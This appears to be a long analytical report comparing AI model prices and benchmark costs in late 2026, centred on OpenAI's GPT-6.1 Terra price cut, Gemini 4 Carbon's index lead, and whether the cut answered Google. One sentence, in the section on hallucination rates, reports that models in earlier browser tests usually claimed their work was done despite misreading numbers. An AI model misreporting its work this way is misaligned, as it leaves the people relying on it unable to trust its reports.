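OpenAI applies the same multipliers to both models, so the percentage reductions are the same in every row. A customer can also change rows when changing models. A company that ran its invoices through the old Terra as a batch, at $1/$6, can now get immediate answers for slightly less. One that paid the old standard rate can now use fast mode for about the same price.

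A customer could also lose the saving by moving to a higher-priced row, which can happen unintentionally when a prompt grows too long. On the new Terra, a request with 270,000 tokens of new input and 2,000 tokens of output costs $0.28. Increasing the input by about 2%, to 275,000 tokens, roughly doubles the price to $0.565, because the higher rates apply to the whole request.

GPT-5.6 Terra has the same surcharge, so the comparison between the two Terras hardly changes, but the comparison with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 does. Sonnet has the same standard rates as Sol for input, cached input and output, but Anthropic charges those rates up to a million tokens. Above OpenAI's threshold, Terra's input rates double and match Sonnet's. In *GPT-6.1 Terra vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Sol*, the cloud engineer Aleksei Aleinikov (2026) calculated that a request with 400,000 tokens of context costs almost the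 same on Terra as on Sonnet, and about twice as much on Sol.

According to OpenAI's rate card for large business customers, people who sign in to Codex with a ChatGPT account pay no surcharge for long prompts and nothing for cache writes. Those who connect Codex through their own API key pay the normal API prices. Customers who need OpenAI to process their data in a particular region pay 10% more.

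### One invoice on three models

To see how these rates combine, suppose an agent handles one step of processing an invoice. It reads 15,000 tokens of instructions and supplier records from the cache and 5,000 tokens of new material, then writes 1,000 tokens. The last column shows what happens if Terra needs twice as many output tokens for the same step.

| Part of the bill | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra, double output |
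|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.01000 | $0.01000 | $0.00500 | $0.00500 |
| Cached input | $0.00300 | $0.00150 | $0.00075 | $0.00075 |
| Output | $0.01200 | $0.01000 | $0.00500 | $0.01000 |
| Total | $0.02500 | $0.02150 | $0.01075 | $0.01575 |

With equal token use, the new Terra costs 57% less than the old one and 50% less than Sol. If Terra writes twice as many tokens as Sol, the saving over Sol falls to about 27%. The saving disappears only when Terra writes 3,150 tokens, more than three times as many as Sol, because its input still costs half as much.

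How much extra output reduces Terra's saving depends on the task. If the task is to draft a proposal from a 500-token brief, and Sol writes 5,000 tokens, nearly the whole bill is for output. Terra would save 50% if it wrote the same amount as Sol, but only 1% if it wrote twice as much. In the 50-step computer task, most of the bill is for screenshots and repeated input, so Terra would still save about 40% over Sol if its output doubled.

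Reasoning counts as output, so a model that reasons at length before entering a single number can produce far more output than another model that enters the same number. A weaker model may need more reasoning, more steps and more corrections to reach the same result.

### Measured cost per task

The cost per task on the Intelligence Index shows how much these differences matter in practice. Artificial Analysis (2026) has included the cached-input discount in this figure since June. All results in the table are at maximum effort.

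| Model | Score, version 4.3 | Cost per task | Score, version 5 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | $1.40 | – | – |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 48 | $0.40 | 51 | $0.96 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | $0.72 | 55 | $1.27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 | 57 | $6.24 |

(The figure for GPT-5.6 Terra comes from version 4.3 and those for GPT-6.1 Terra and Sol from its revision 4.3.2. Astra had the same score and cost on both, so the revision probably changed little.)

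#### The old Terra and the new one

The move from GPT-5.6 Terra to GPT-6.1 Terra brought the largest saving. The cost per task fell by 71%, and the score rose by six points.

Lower prices could explain all of this only if cached input had made up roughly four-fifths of the old model's bill. That is possible for agents that resend a lot of material, but it is more likely that the new Terra also used somewhat fewer tokens, or at least fewer of some kind.

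However, the old Terra was easy to beat on cost. Artificial Analysis found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash matched its score of 42 for only $0.25 per task. The new Terra costs 60% more per task than GLM-5.3-Flash but scores six points higher. Its 71% saving over the old Terra reflects how expensive the old model had become as much as how cheap the new one is.

#### Terra and Sol

Terra cost 44% less per task than Sol on version 4.3.2. Aleinikov attributes the six-point gap between this and the larger per-token saving to Terra's token use, reporting that it generated 130 million output tokens to Sol's 67 million.

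At list prices, then, the two models' output cost almost the same, about $650 for Terra and $670 for Sol, so nearly all of Terra's saving must have come from input. If both models processed the same amount of input, output can have been only about an eighth of Sol's bill. With a larger share, Terra's writing twice as much would have reduced its saving by far more than six points.

The change from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol also suggests that input makes up most of these bills. Both models have a list price of $2/$10, but the cached rate fell from $0.20 to $0.10. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) found that the newer model used roughly 10% to 30% more output tokens, yet cost 31% less per task at maximum effort. Either cached input made up well over half of GPT-6 Sol's bill, or GPT-6.1 Sol also processed less input. A customer who looked only at the list price would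 have expected the newer model to cost more.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 is the clearest example of why list price is a poor guide to cost. Aleinikov reports that on the earlier index it generated 420 million output tokens and cost $5.46 per task, 7.6 times as much as Sol. Part of the gap may be due to Sonnet's cached rate, which was higher until Anthropic cut it to match Sol's on 7 October. But the two models had the same output rate, and Sonnet generated more than six times as many output tokens as Sol.

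#### Terra and Astra

OpenAI advertises Terra at a tenth of Astra's price per token. Terra cost about an eighth as much per task as Astra on version 4.3.2, and between a sixth and a seventh as much on version 5. These savings are smaller than the difference in token prices, but still very large for a model that scored five or six points lower. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task on version 5, more than ten times as much as Terra, so OpenAI's ninefold claim looks reasonable on this broader set of tasks too.

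### Why Terra's costs rose on version 5

Terra's price was the same on both versions of the index, but its cost per task rose from $0.40 to $0.96, a factor of 2.4. Sol's rose by a factor of only 1.8, so Terra went from being 44% cheaper than Sol per task to 24% cheaper.

Part of the increase probably comes from removing cheap tasks from the test, which raises the average cost per task. For example, if a test has 90 short questions that cost $0.05 each and ten long jobs that cost $3.50 each, the average is about $0.40. Removing 60 of the short questions raises the average to about $0.91, although no individual task costs more than before.

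For version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of academic questions, with a refined set of 1,000. It also added 70 scientific research tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science and 132 programming tasks from FrontierCode 2.0. In FrontierCode, an agent has to change a real open-source project in a way the project's maintainer would accept. The agent may have to read many files, edit several of them and run tests, and the program running the agent resends much of that material at each step.

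The new tasks are also harder. The index dropped the 30 physics questions that seven leading models had solved on every attempt and kept the 40 harder ones. At maximum effort, a model tends to keep working on a problem it can't solve easily, and the customer pays for all the unsuccessful reasoning.

These changes affect every model, so they don't by themselves explain why Terra's costs rose faster than Sol's. Since all of Terra's rates are half of Sol's, doubling Terra's cost shows what its tokens would have cost at Sol's prices. That comes to $0.80 on version 4.3.2, which is 11% more than Sol's cost, and $1.92 on version 5, which is 51% more. Terra needed slightly more tokens than Sol on the earlier tasks, but far more on the new ones. The most likely reason is that hard tasks are harder for Terra than for Sol, and it works on them for longer.

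The extra work wasn't all wasted, since Terra scored 42% on FrontierCode, level with Astra and Sonnet 5.5 and apparently ahead of Sol. That is surprisingly good for a model that OpenAI doesn't recommend primarily for programming. A customer might reasonably pay for more tokens if they lead to a better program.

Whether 44% or 24% is the better estimate of the saving depends on the work. The older index included GDPval-AA, which tests professional tasks, and AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents. Version 5 dropped both and takes half of its score from coding and science. The older figure may be the better guide for a company that processes invoices, while a research group that wants an agent to run experiments should expect a saving closer to the newer one.

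### What a buyer should measure

#### Reasoning effort

Terra and Sol both run at medium effort by default, so most customers' costs won't match Artificial Analysis' results at maximum effort. The effort setting can matter more than the choice of model. On version 5, raising Opus 5.5 from low to maximum effort increased its cost per task from $0.98 to $10.04 and its score from 35 to 58. Terra at maximum effort cost about as much as Opus at low effort and scored 16 points higher.

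Terra could compare less well with Sol at a lower setting. Sol scored 55 at maximum effort and about 35 at low effort. If a setting in between scores 51 for less than $0.96, Sol is the cheaper way to match Terra's best result on these tasks. It is therefore more useful for a buyer to compare the cheapest setting of each model that does the job well enough than to compare both at the same setting. Maximum effort may not give the best result either. On Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents, Sol scored three points higher at xhigh than at max.

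Terra also has a "pro" mode for difficult requests, which runs the same model at the same rates per token. MapleHill Labs' *GPT-6.1 Terra Pro API Pricing & Speed* (2026) warns that this mode uses far more tokens. A company that turns it on could easily lose the savings it expected from switching to Terra.

#### Failed attempts

Artificial Analysis' cost per task includes the tasks a model fails, but a business usually cares about the cost per solved task.

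Counting the cost of failed attempts can make Terra's saving larger. In OpenAI's tests on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the new Terra solved 50.3% of the tasks and the old one 21.5%. If each attempt cost half as much on the new model, the cost per solved task would be 79% lower, because the customer would also pay for fewer failures. Compared with a stronger model such as Sol, counting failures will usually make Terra's saving smaller.

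#### The cost of checking

Someone also has to find out which attempts failed. If a customer can discard bad results and try again, the cost of a usable result is approximately:

cost per accepted result = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ share of attempts accepted

If an employee who costs $30 an hour spends 20 seconds checking each invoice, the check adds 16.7 cents to a step that costs 1.1 cents on Terra and 2.2 cents on Sol. If 95% of each model's results are acceptable, an accepted invoice costs 18.7 cents with Terra and 19.8 cents with Sol. Terra's saving falls from 50% to 6%, and it disappears if Terra's acceptance rate drops below about 90% while Sol's stays at 95%.

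If a program can do the checking for almost nothing, for instance by comparing each invoice with the matching purchase order, the token price matters much more. With Sol still at 95%, Terra would be cheaper even if half of its attempts failed. This assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which isn't always true. A model that misreads a smudged digit once may well misread it again, and a person will then have to handle the invoice.

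A company can measure its own saving by running both models on the same few hundred past jobs and recording the four kinds of tokens, the number of attempts and the minutes employees spend checking and correcting the results. The total cost of all the jobs is a better comparison than the cost of a typical one, because a few long or repeatedly failed jobs can account for much of the bill. If employees' time is the largest cost, a model whose work is quicker to check will save more than one with cheaper tokens.

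## Gemini 4 Carbon's first place and what it measured

Google sells Gemini 4 Carbon for harder and longer work than OpenAI recommends Terra for. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), the company's 28 October announcement, presents it as Google's strongest model and highlights cybersecurity and long-horizon tasks, which take an AI agent many steps to finish. Carbon took first place on version 5 of the Intelligence Index the same day with 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5, and held it for about 12 days.

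### Access and price

Google gave selected cybersecurity defenders access to Carbon before most customers, because a model that finds security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the early-access program, which is meant for organizations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the program also offers a specialized cybersecurity version with fewer guardrails.

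Google made Carbon generally available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Developers use it through Google's paid API, and consumers in the United States need a Google AI Ultra subscription, which starts at $99.99 a month. Terra had been on sale since 26 October, so for about two weeks a business with invoices to process could buy Terra but probably not Carbon.

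Carbon's standard list price is $4/$20, the same as Opus 5.5's and four times Terra's. Google launched it at a 50% discount, or $2/$10, the same as GPT-6.1 Sol's price and twice Terra's. At the standard price, cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens, the same 95% discount as Terra's.

The discount had no confirmed end date when Google announced the model. By the general release, Google had set the end date as 30 November, and Artificial Analysis still gave that date on 18 November. The standard price should therefore have applied since 1 December, but Google may have extended the discount, as OpenAI did with a similar promotion for GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's current price list shows which price applies.

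### How nine tests become one score

The table lists the nine tests in the index's four equally weighted areas and the model that led each test after Carbon's results came in.

| Area | Test | Tasks | Weight | Private | Leader on 28 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 91 | 15% | Yes | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 5% | Yes | Gemini 4 Carbon |
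| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 100 | 5% | No | Muse Wonder |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 15% | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% | No | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 15% | No | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard problems | 40 | 10% | Yes | GPT-6 Astra |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 | 15% | Yes | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 10% | No | Gemini 4 Carbon |

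Artificial Analysis calculates the total by putting each result on a scale from 0 to 100, multiplying it by the test's weight and adding up the products. Most results are already percentages. For example, Carbon answered 58% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. Accuracy on that test has a weight of 10%, so it contributed 5.8 points to Carbon's total of 59.

AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects, needs a conversion because its result is an Elo rating, a measure borrowed from chess that reflects how a player does in head-to-head contests. In this case AI judges compare the files that two models produced for the same task, and the rating also takes account of how many fixed requirements each model met. According to Artificial Analysis, the conversion is:

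result = (Elo − 500) ÷ 2,000 × 100

Carbon's rating of 1609 converts to 55.5, which contributes 8.3 points to the index at a 15% weight. A difference of 133 Elo points moves the index by one point. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the test with 1812, but earned only about 1.5 more index points from it than Carbon did.

Artificial Analysis freezes the Elo rating it uses in a model's total, according to Raschka (2026), who lists index scores in an online gallery of AI models. The rating on the model's page can change afterward, so recalculating a total from current figures may give a slightly different answer.

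The tests marked "private" account for 60% of the weight. Their questions or answers are not public, so a model is less likely to have seen them during training and scored well from memory. Of the four tests Carbon leads, AA-Omniscience and AutomationBench-AA (20% of the weight combined) are private, while Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond (25%) are public. There is no sign that Google trained Carbon on the public tests, but that is harder to rule out than for the private ones.

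The index is a weak measure of cybersecurity skill, Carbon's main selling point. None of the nine tests is devoted to cybersecurity, though it is one of several subjects in Terminal-Bench 4.0. The index covers long tasks much better. In Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, an agent may take up to 1,000 steps.

### Where Carbon led and where it didn't

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Carbon's results at high reasoning effort. The other models in this table ran at maximum effort.

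| Model | Score, version 5 | List price | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | $4/$20 | $7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $4/$20 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $10/$50 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $2/$10 | $1.27 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 51 | $1/$5 | $0.96 |

Carbon led four of the nine tests, mainly in science and factual knowledge, and no other model led more than one. It was also a large improvement on Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 50 at almost the same cost per task.

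Carbon led neither coding test. On Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents, where each model works inside a programming tool, Carbon scored 59 and Opus 5.5 scored 62. By 18 November both scores had fallen by four points, to 55 and 58, presumably because the firm had revised the index. Second place was still a good result for Google, whose models had usually done poorly at this work.

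Carbon's results on office work were mixed. On AA-Briefcase, which covers the kind of reports and presentations a manager might ask for, it rated 126 points higher than Argon, mostly because its documents looked better, but several models were still ahead of it. Carbon led AutomationBench-AA, another knowledge-work test, which measures how well an agent moves information between business applications. The agent carries out jobs in finance, sales, support and other departments through simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Google Sheets and Salesforce, and it scores zero for a whole task if it breaks one of the task's rules.

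#### What an 11% hallucination rate means

Carbon's largest advantage over its closest rivals was in AA-Omniscience, where its hallucination rate was 11%, compared with 50% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Of the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share to which it gives a wrong answer instead of responding that it doesn't know. A 50% rate therefore doesn't mean that Opus gets half of its answers wrong.

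Carbon failed to answer 42% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of those, or about 5% of all the questions. Artificial Analysis's overall score for the test is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Opus scored 48, which implies it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong. So Opus probably answered more questions correctly than Carbon, which got 58% right, but was more than three times as likely to give a wrong answer.

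Argon's hallucination rate was 4%, lower than Carbon's, although the headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) in Tom's Hardware described Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon's share of correct answers was ten percentage points higher than Argon's, but it guessed more often when it lacked the correct answer.

AA-Omniscience tests recall of facts, so a model that declines to guess the date of a court ruling may still enter a smudged 3 as an 8 without a warning. A company that processes invoices should value such warnings, since the models in the earlier browser tests usually reported their work as done even when they had misread a number.

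### What a one-point lead can show

The announcement of Carbon's first place gives the scores as whole numbers, 59 for Carbon and 58 for Opus, without a margin of error. Because of rounding alone, the actual gap could be anything from almost zero to almost two points. Scores of 58.5 and 58.4 would round to 59 and 58, and so would 59.4 and 57.5.

Chance is a larger problem, because half of the index depends on the 308 tasks in coding and science. CritPt has only 40 problems and a weight of 10%, so each problem is worth a quarter of a point. Opus would have gained a full point by solving four more of them on every attempt. Solving five more tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science would have had about the same effect.

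If these 308 tasks are treated as a random sample of similar ones, these four tests alone give a model's total a standard error of roughly 1.5 points at most. In about one case in three, a different sample of tasks would put the score further than that from its long-run average. Carbon and Opus took the same tests, so some of this error cancels out when the two are compared, but a one-point gap is still too small to show that Carbon is the better model in general. Its nine-point gain over Argon is far too large to be explained by chance variation in the tasks.

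Changes in grading can also move a score by a point. Carbon's score was 60 by 18 November, probably because Artificial Analysis had regraded every model's CritPt answers that month. The index update that Artificial Analysis (2026) released in August also raised scores slightly by improving the grading.

The choice of weights had a clearer effect on the ranking than any of this. Artificial Analysis gives 5% of the index to avoiding hallucinations. Carbon scored 89 on that component (100 minus its hallucination rate) and Opus scored 50, a gap worth almost two points on the index. Carbon's total lead was only about one point, so without this component Opus would almost certainly have stayed first. A customer who checks every fact anyway might reasonably prefer Opus, while one who publishes answers without checking them might think 5% is too little.

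The ranking shows at most that Carbon was now among the best models available. That was still a considerable achievement for Google, since Anthropic and OpenAI had held the top five places the day before.

### Do Carbon and Terra compete for the same work?

Terra's price can only be a move against Carbon if some customers would choose between the two. Both are general-purpose models that read text and images and can run as agents, so a company that wants to automate its accounts could use either. Carbon also leads on AutomationBench-AA, which tests the kind of routine business work that OpenAI promotes Terra for.

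The price difference can also be small compared with the cost of a mistake. In the earlier example, one step of processing an invoice costs 1.1 cents on Terra. With the same number of tokens, it would cost 4.3 cents on Carbon at the standard price and 2.2 cents with the launch discount. At the standard price, Carbon would recover its extra cost by preventing one $2 correction in every 62 invoices, or one unnoticed $50 error in about 1,550. It could therefore make sense for a business with costly errors to test both models, though Carbon's index score doesn't show that it reads invoices more accurately.

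On harder work the cost difference is much larger. Carbon cost about eight times as much per task as Terra on the index, or about four times as much with the launch discount. Its standard rates for input, cached input and output are all four times Terra's, so the eightfold difference implies that it also used roughly twice as many tokens. Carbon was also slower, taking about 36 minutes per task. Le Recul's figure for Terra was 11 minutes.

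The eightfold figure applies mainly to long jobs. According to its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, Artificial Analysis weights each test's average cost the same way as its score, so the 70 scientific research tasks count for more than the 1,000 academic questions in HLE-Diamond. On short, routine tasks that need little reasoning, the difference might be closer to fourfold.

OpenAI also sells closer rivals to Carbon, and Google sells a closer rival to Terra. A customer who finds Terra too weak can move to GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored only four points below Carbon at about a sixth of the cost per task. A customer considering Carbon is more likely to compare it with Opus 5.5, which has the same list price, or with GPT-6 Astra than with Terra. For high-volume work, Google already had Gemini 3.8 Flash. Franzen's price comparison lists it at $0.75/$3.75 until the end of the year, somewhat less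 than Terra. If OpenAI wanted to take routine work from Google, Flash was a more obvious target than Carbon.

#### Using both models

Some customers may buy both. In a post about a different expensive model, Claude Fable 5.2, O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, argued that developers should send tasks to cheap, fast models and turn to the most powerful ones only when those fail. With Terra and Carbon, the average cost would be:

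cost per task = Terra's cost + share of tasks Terra fails × Carbon's cost

If Terra fails half of the tasks and Carbon redoes them, the average cost per task on the index would be $0.96 + 0.5 × $7.76, or $4.84, which is 38% less than using Carbon for everything. Trying Terra first saves money if it succeeds at more than about one task in eight. This leaves out the cost of checking which tasks Terra failed, which can be large if a person has to do it.

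GitHub's Copilot Fusion, released the same day as Carbon, suggests that mixing models can work. It divides programming work between Anthropic and OpenAI models, and Artificial Analysis found that it scored two points below Opus 5.5 on the coding agent index at half the cost per task.

Carbon and Terra mostly do different jobs. Terra suits large volumes of routine work, and Carbon suits difficult projects where a better result is worth several dollars and half an hour. They overlap on routine work where mistakes are expensive, but that overlap is probably too small for either model's price to affect the other's sales much.

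### The standings in November and December

Carbon lost first place to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, the day before Carbon's general release. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model a score of 65. Fable's six-point lead is much harder to attribute to chance than Carbon's one-point lead. Fable cost $26.54 per task, more than three times as much as Carbon, and took about 44 minutes.

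Leads on this kind of ranking used to last longer. The research group Epoch AI, which combines test results into its own index, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after the model's release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The two indexes use different tests and methods, so these periods aren't directly comparable with Carbon's 12 days, but they suggest that customers should now pay little for first place alone.

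OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then took second place. On 18 November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Neon entered the ranking in third place with 61 points. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put Carbon one point behind Neon.

Neon was a more serious problem for Carbon than the lost ranking, because it gave Google's own customers a better deal only eight days after Carbon's general release. Neon's list price is $3/$15. At xhigh, its highest effort setting, it cost $6.44 and took about 21 minutes per task, compared with $7.76 and 36 minutes for Carbon. At high effort, it matched Carbon's score for less than half of what Carbon cost at its standard price.

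On GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents, Neon scored 33.4% at high effort but 28.0% at xhigh. A company that reads contracts or technical reports could therefore pay more for worse results by choosing xhigh, the setting with the highest overall score.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were still among the strongest public models in early December. These changes affected Terra's position less than Carbon's because Terra had never been near the top of the ranking. Terra's buyers had more reason to watch for cheaper models that could do the same routine work.

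## Whether the price cut was an answer to Google

The claim that OpenAI cut its price in reply to Google comes from one sentence in the summary above PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* (2026), published on 29 October. The summary reports that Google took first place on the Intelligence Index with Gemini 4 Carbon and that "OpenAI answered by halving the price of its mid-tier model". But OpenAI released Terra two days before Google announced Carbon, so it can't have been reacting to the announcement or the ranking. OpenAI could still have been reacting to an earlier move by Google or preparing for one it expected.

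### A sentence in a weekly roundup

The claim is weaker elsewhere in the same article. The headline joins the two events with "as" and the description written for search engines uses "while", neither of which implies that one caused the other. The article is a roundup of AI news that also covers new voice models and small models for phones, and the sentence about OpenAI continues with Moonshot's work on financial research. "Answered" may be little more than a transition between items.

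PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unveils Half-Price AI Model to Target Enterprise Automation* (2026), published on launch day, presented Terra as a tool for business automation. It opened with OpenAI's own pitch that Terra costs half as much as two other OpenAI models and can take over high-volume work such as entering invoices. Three days later, Terra was being described as a reply to a competitor, although the product and its price were the same and the only new development was Google's announcement.

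Only PYMNTS appears to have called Terra a reply to Google. TMTPost's long article about the reactions to Terra did not mention Google or Gemini, and the users it quoted wanted something better than Anthropic's Claude. *오픈AI, API 가격 50% 낮춘 'GPT-6.1 테라' 공개* (최, 2026), a report for the Korean news site inews24, compared Terra only with other OpenAI models. EconoTimes compared the new price with those of GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. On 28 October, LeMagIT said the price continued OpenAI's aggressive pricing strategy.

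Most of these articles appeared before Carbon did, so its absence from them proves nothing. But Google was already selling other models that competed with OpenAI's, and a reporter who saw Terra as a move against Google could have mentioned one of those.

### The order of events

The table lists the main releases and price changes by OpenAI and Google, along with the new version of the index.

| Date | Company | Event |
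|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI | Cuts the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% and of Luna by 80% |
| 13 August | Google | Introduces Gemini 3.7 Flash at $0.75/$3.75 |
| 22 September | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6 Sol at $2/$10 |
| 29 September | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6.1 Sol with a larger discount on cached input |
| 30 September | Google | Is offering Gemini 4 Argon to selected users at $2/$10, half its standard price |
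| Mid-October | Google | Opens Argon to the public |
| 26 October | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6.1 Terra at $1/$5 |
| 27 October | Artificial Analysis | Publishes version 5 of the Intelligence Index |
| 28 October | Google | Announces Carbon, which takes first place |
| 10 November | Google | Makes Carbon generally available |

On 26 October, Google did not hold first place on the Artificial Analysis index, so OpenAI could not have been responding to a Google lead there. Google's best public model, Argon, scored 53 on the version then in use, five points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis had not yet published the version that Carbon would lead.

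The dates do not rule out that OpenAI priced Terra in response to an earlier Google product. They also do not show when OpenAI chose the price. A company needs months to develop a model but can change its price the night before launch, so proof that OpenAI had planned Terra since the summer would not show that it had already settled on $1/$5 then.

### Did OpenAI expect Carbon?

OpenAI had reason to expect a stronger Gemini model. In July, Google said it had begun its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for Gemini 4, according to The Next Web's *Google shipped three cheap Gemini models and a Mythos rival*. The first Gemini 4 model was out by the end of September.

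In June 2026, PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* cited a Reuters report that OpenAI was weighing large price cuts because it anticipated similar ones from Anthropic. OpenAI may well have planned for cuts by Google too.

Even if OpenAI expected a better Gemini, there is no public evidence that it knew the model would arrive on 28 October, take first place or start at half price. The theory is also hard to test, because almost anything OpenAI released in October would fit it. An internal memo or a launch date that OpenAI suddenly moved forward would support it, but neither is publicly known.

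Cutting Terra's price would also have been an odd way to prepare for Carbon's launch, since the two models mostly do different jobs. If OpenAI wanted to weaken the launch by price alone, a cut to Sol or Astra would have made more sense.

### Was it an answer to Argon?

If the price cut was an answer to Google, Argon is more likely than Carbon to have prompted it, because Argon came out first. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September, called the model Google's first proprietary release above the Flash class in more than seven months. Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on the index and returned Google to the index's top three laboratories. Google set a standard price of $4/$20 and halved it for at least a month, so the discount should still have applied when Terra came out.

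Argon was also good at the kind of work OpenAI had in mind for Terra. It scored 78% on AutomationBench-AA, which tests routine jobs in business applications, seven points ahead of second-place Claude Sonnet 5.5. That result would have given OpenAI good reason to worry about losing office automation to Google.

But Argon put little pressure on OpenAI's prices. Artificial Analysis found that Argon cost $1.99 per task even with Google's discount, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 and scored only one point lower. Argon averaged 62,000 output tokens per task, more than twice as many as Astra. Customers who cared about cost already had a reason to prefer OpenAI, and Argon's cost would double to $3.98 per task when the discount ended.

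Google's discounted launch price for Carbon in October, $2/$10, was also what OpenAI had been charging for GPT-6 Sol since 22 September. If similar prices a few weeks apart show that the later company was responding to the earlier one, then Google was responding to OpenAI. Google may well have chosen the price with Sol in mind, but $2 and $10 are also round numbers and half of $4 and $20, and Google has not explained the choice.

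### Gemini Flash was a closer competitor

The best argument that OpenAI cut Terra's price in response to Google involves Flash, Google's line of cheaper and faster models. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called Flash the company's "workhorse" series, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Terra competes in the middle of the market, and in July The Next Web argued that cheap, fast models could win that part of the market for Google while it worked on a stronger model.

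Google also kept lowering its Flash prices. Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) reported in August that Gemini 3.7 Flash would start at $0.75/$3.75, half the initial price of Gemini 3.6 Flash. Its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the same price in the autumn.

The old Terra looked expensive next to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Flash scored 41 on the index, 12 points below Argon, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 42. For that extra point, customers paid 2.7 times as much for input and 3.2 times as much for output. The difference in cost per task may have been smaller if Flash used more tokens, but many customers would at least have tried the cheaper model.

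GPT-6.1 Terra largely solved that problem for OpenAI. It scored 48, seven points more than Flash, and costs a third more per token. If Google ends its introductory price and returns to Gemini 3.6 Flash's original price of $1.50/$7.50, Terra will be cheaper.

Still, the cut did not bring Terra's price below Flash's, though one might expect a direct reply to do so. OpenAI also had a much cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10/$0.50. The prices show at most that Flash was one of several products that made $2/$12 hard to justify. Another was the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, which matched the old Terra's score at less than a fifth of the cost per task.

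### Terra's price follows from Sol's

Terra's $1 price is easier to predict from OpenAI's own price list than from any Google product. The next table compares the input prices of the newest Sol and the newest Terra after each price change. The $5 price for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, and the $4 price comes from the promotion that began on 21 August.

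| From | Newest Sol | Newest Terra | Terra as a share of Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | $5 | $2.50 | 50% |
| 30 July | $5 | $2 | 40% |
| 21 August | $4 | $2 | 50% |
| 22 September | $2 | $2 | 100% |
| 26 October | $2 | $1 | 50% |

Terra's input normally cost about half as much as Sol's, except for almost five weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, when the two cost the same. OpenAI could not reasonably have sold a new Terra at $2, since buyers could get Sol, which is better at most tasks, for the same price. The new Terra's $1 price restored the usual ratio. OpenAI also carried over the larger discount on cached input that it had introduced with GPT-6.1 Sol.

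The important decision was therefore probably the price of GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI announced on 22 September, about a week before Argon. Artificial Analysis put the cut from GPT-5.6 Sol at 50%, which is correct for that model's promotional price, but the cut from its earlier $5 input price was 60%. OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna the same day, and Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that both new models cost half as much as their predecessors or less. Terra was then the only one of the three older tiers without a cheaper successor. After OpenAI halved Terra's price in October, all three tiers were cheaper.

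This explanation has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI has never said that it sets Terra's price as a fraction of Sol's, and five rows are little evidence that it does. Second, OpenAI may have had Google in mind when it priced Sol a month earlier, though Anthropic is at least as likely a target. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their leading models within hours of each other on 22 September. Franzen compared Sol's price with that of Anthropic's Sonnet models.

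### Other possible motives

#### Competition with Anthropic

OpenAI's launch materials fit a rivalry with Anthropic better than one with Google. OpenAI compared Terra with Claude Opus 5.5 when it made its ninefold cost claim. Google's Argon was already on public sale at the same standard price as Opus, so OpenAI could have made a similar claim about price per token against Google.

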